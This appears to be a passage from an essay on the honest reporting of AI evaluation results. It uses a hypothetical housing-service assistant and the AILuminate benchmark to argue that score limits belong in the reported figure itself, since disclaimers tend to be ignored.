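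| Abstract | A stability score of 0.92 shows that the assistant is ready for public use | The assistant contradicted itself on 80 of 1,000 questions, so at least 4% of its answers were wrong; its failure rate in use is unknown |
| Conclusion | Public services can rely on the assistant | The assistant contradicts itself on some test questions, and nobody has yet measured how often it fails applicants |

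### If nobody reads the disclaimer

One objection is that careful wording changes little, because people copy the number without the limits. McGregor and colleagues note that companies often report benchmark scores for commercial products, whatever a benchmark's developers intended. AILuminate even encourages quick decisions. Ghosh and colleagues write that its single grade should help nontechnical users answer questions such as "Should I release this system?", though they also state that no evaluation can guarantee safety. Their appendix lists safeguards that the benchmark had not adopted, including a prominent statement of low coverage.

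Rules for advertisers can be stronger than a disclaimer. Companies that advertise AILuminate results must give the version number, label results from retired versions as obsolete, and use the same system that MLCommons tested. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. But these rules mainly prevent misleading use of outdated or mismatched results, and they don't require companies to repeat the warning about what a good grade means.

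Another approach is to publish results in a form that is hard to misuse. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) states that this early version of the benchmark "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems", and for that reason it anonymises every model tested. No company could advertise a grade from the paper, but the prompts and software were public, so anyone could run them on a named model.

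The housing team could include the limit in the number by reporting "between 80 and 1,920 wrong answers out of 2,000" instead of a stability score of 0.92. Both come from the same data, but the range is much harder to mistake for approval. Calling the original figure "agreement between two wordings" would also help, since "stability" sounds like a general property of the assistant.

A range this wide gives a buyer little help in choosing between two assistants, and the buyer may prefer a competitor that advertises a single high score. Someone who wants to mislead could also quote only the 80. There is still a stronger case for building the limit into the figure than for relying on a disclaimer, because anyone who copies the whole figure also copies the uncertainty.

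Benchmark developers have rarely studied how the presentation of a score affects what readers do with it. Of the 26 benchmarks that McGregor and colleagues scored, only AILuminate earned credit for asking potential users how it should present its results. The housing team could run a small experiment by giving some office staff the 0.92 and others the range, then asking both groups whether they would launch the assistant.
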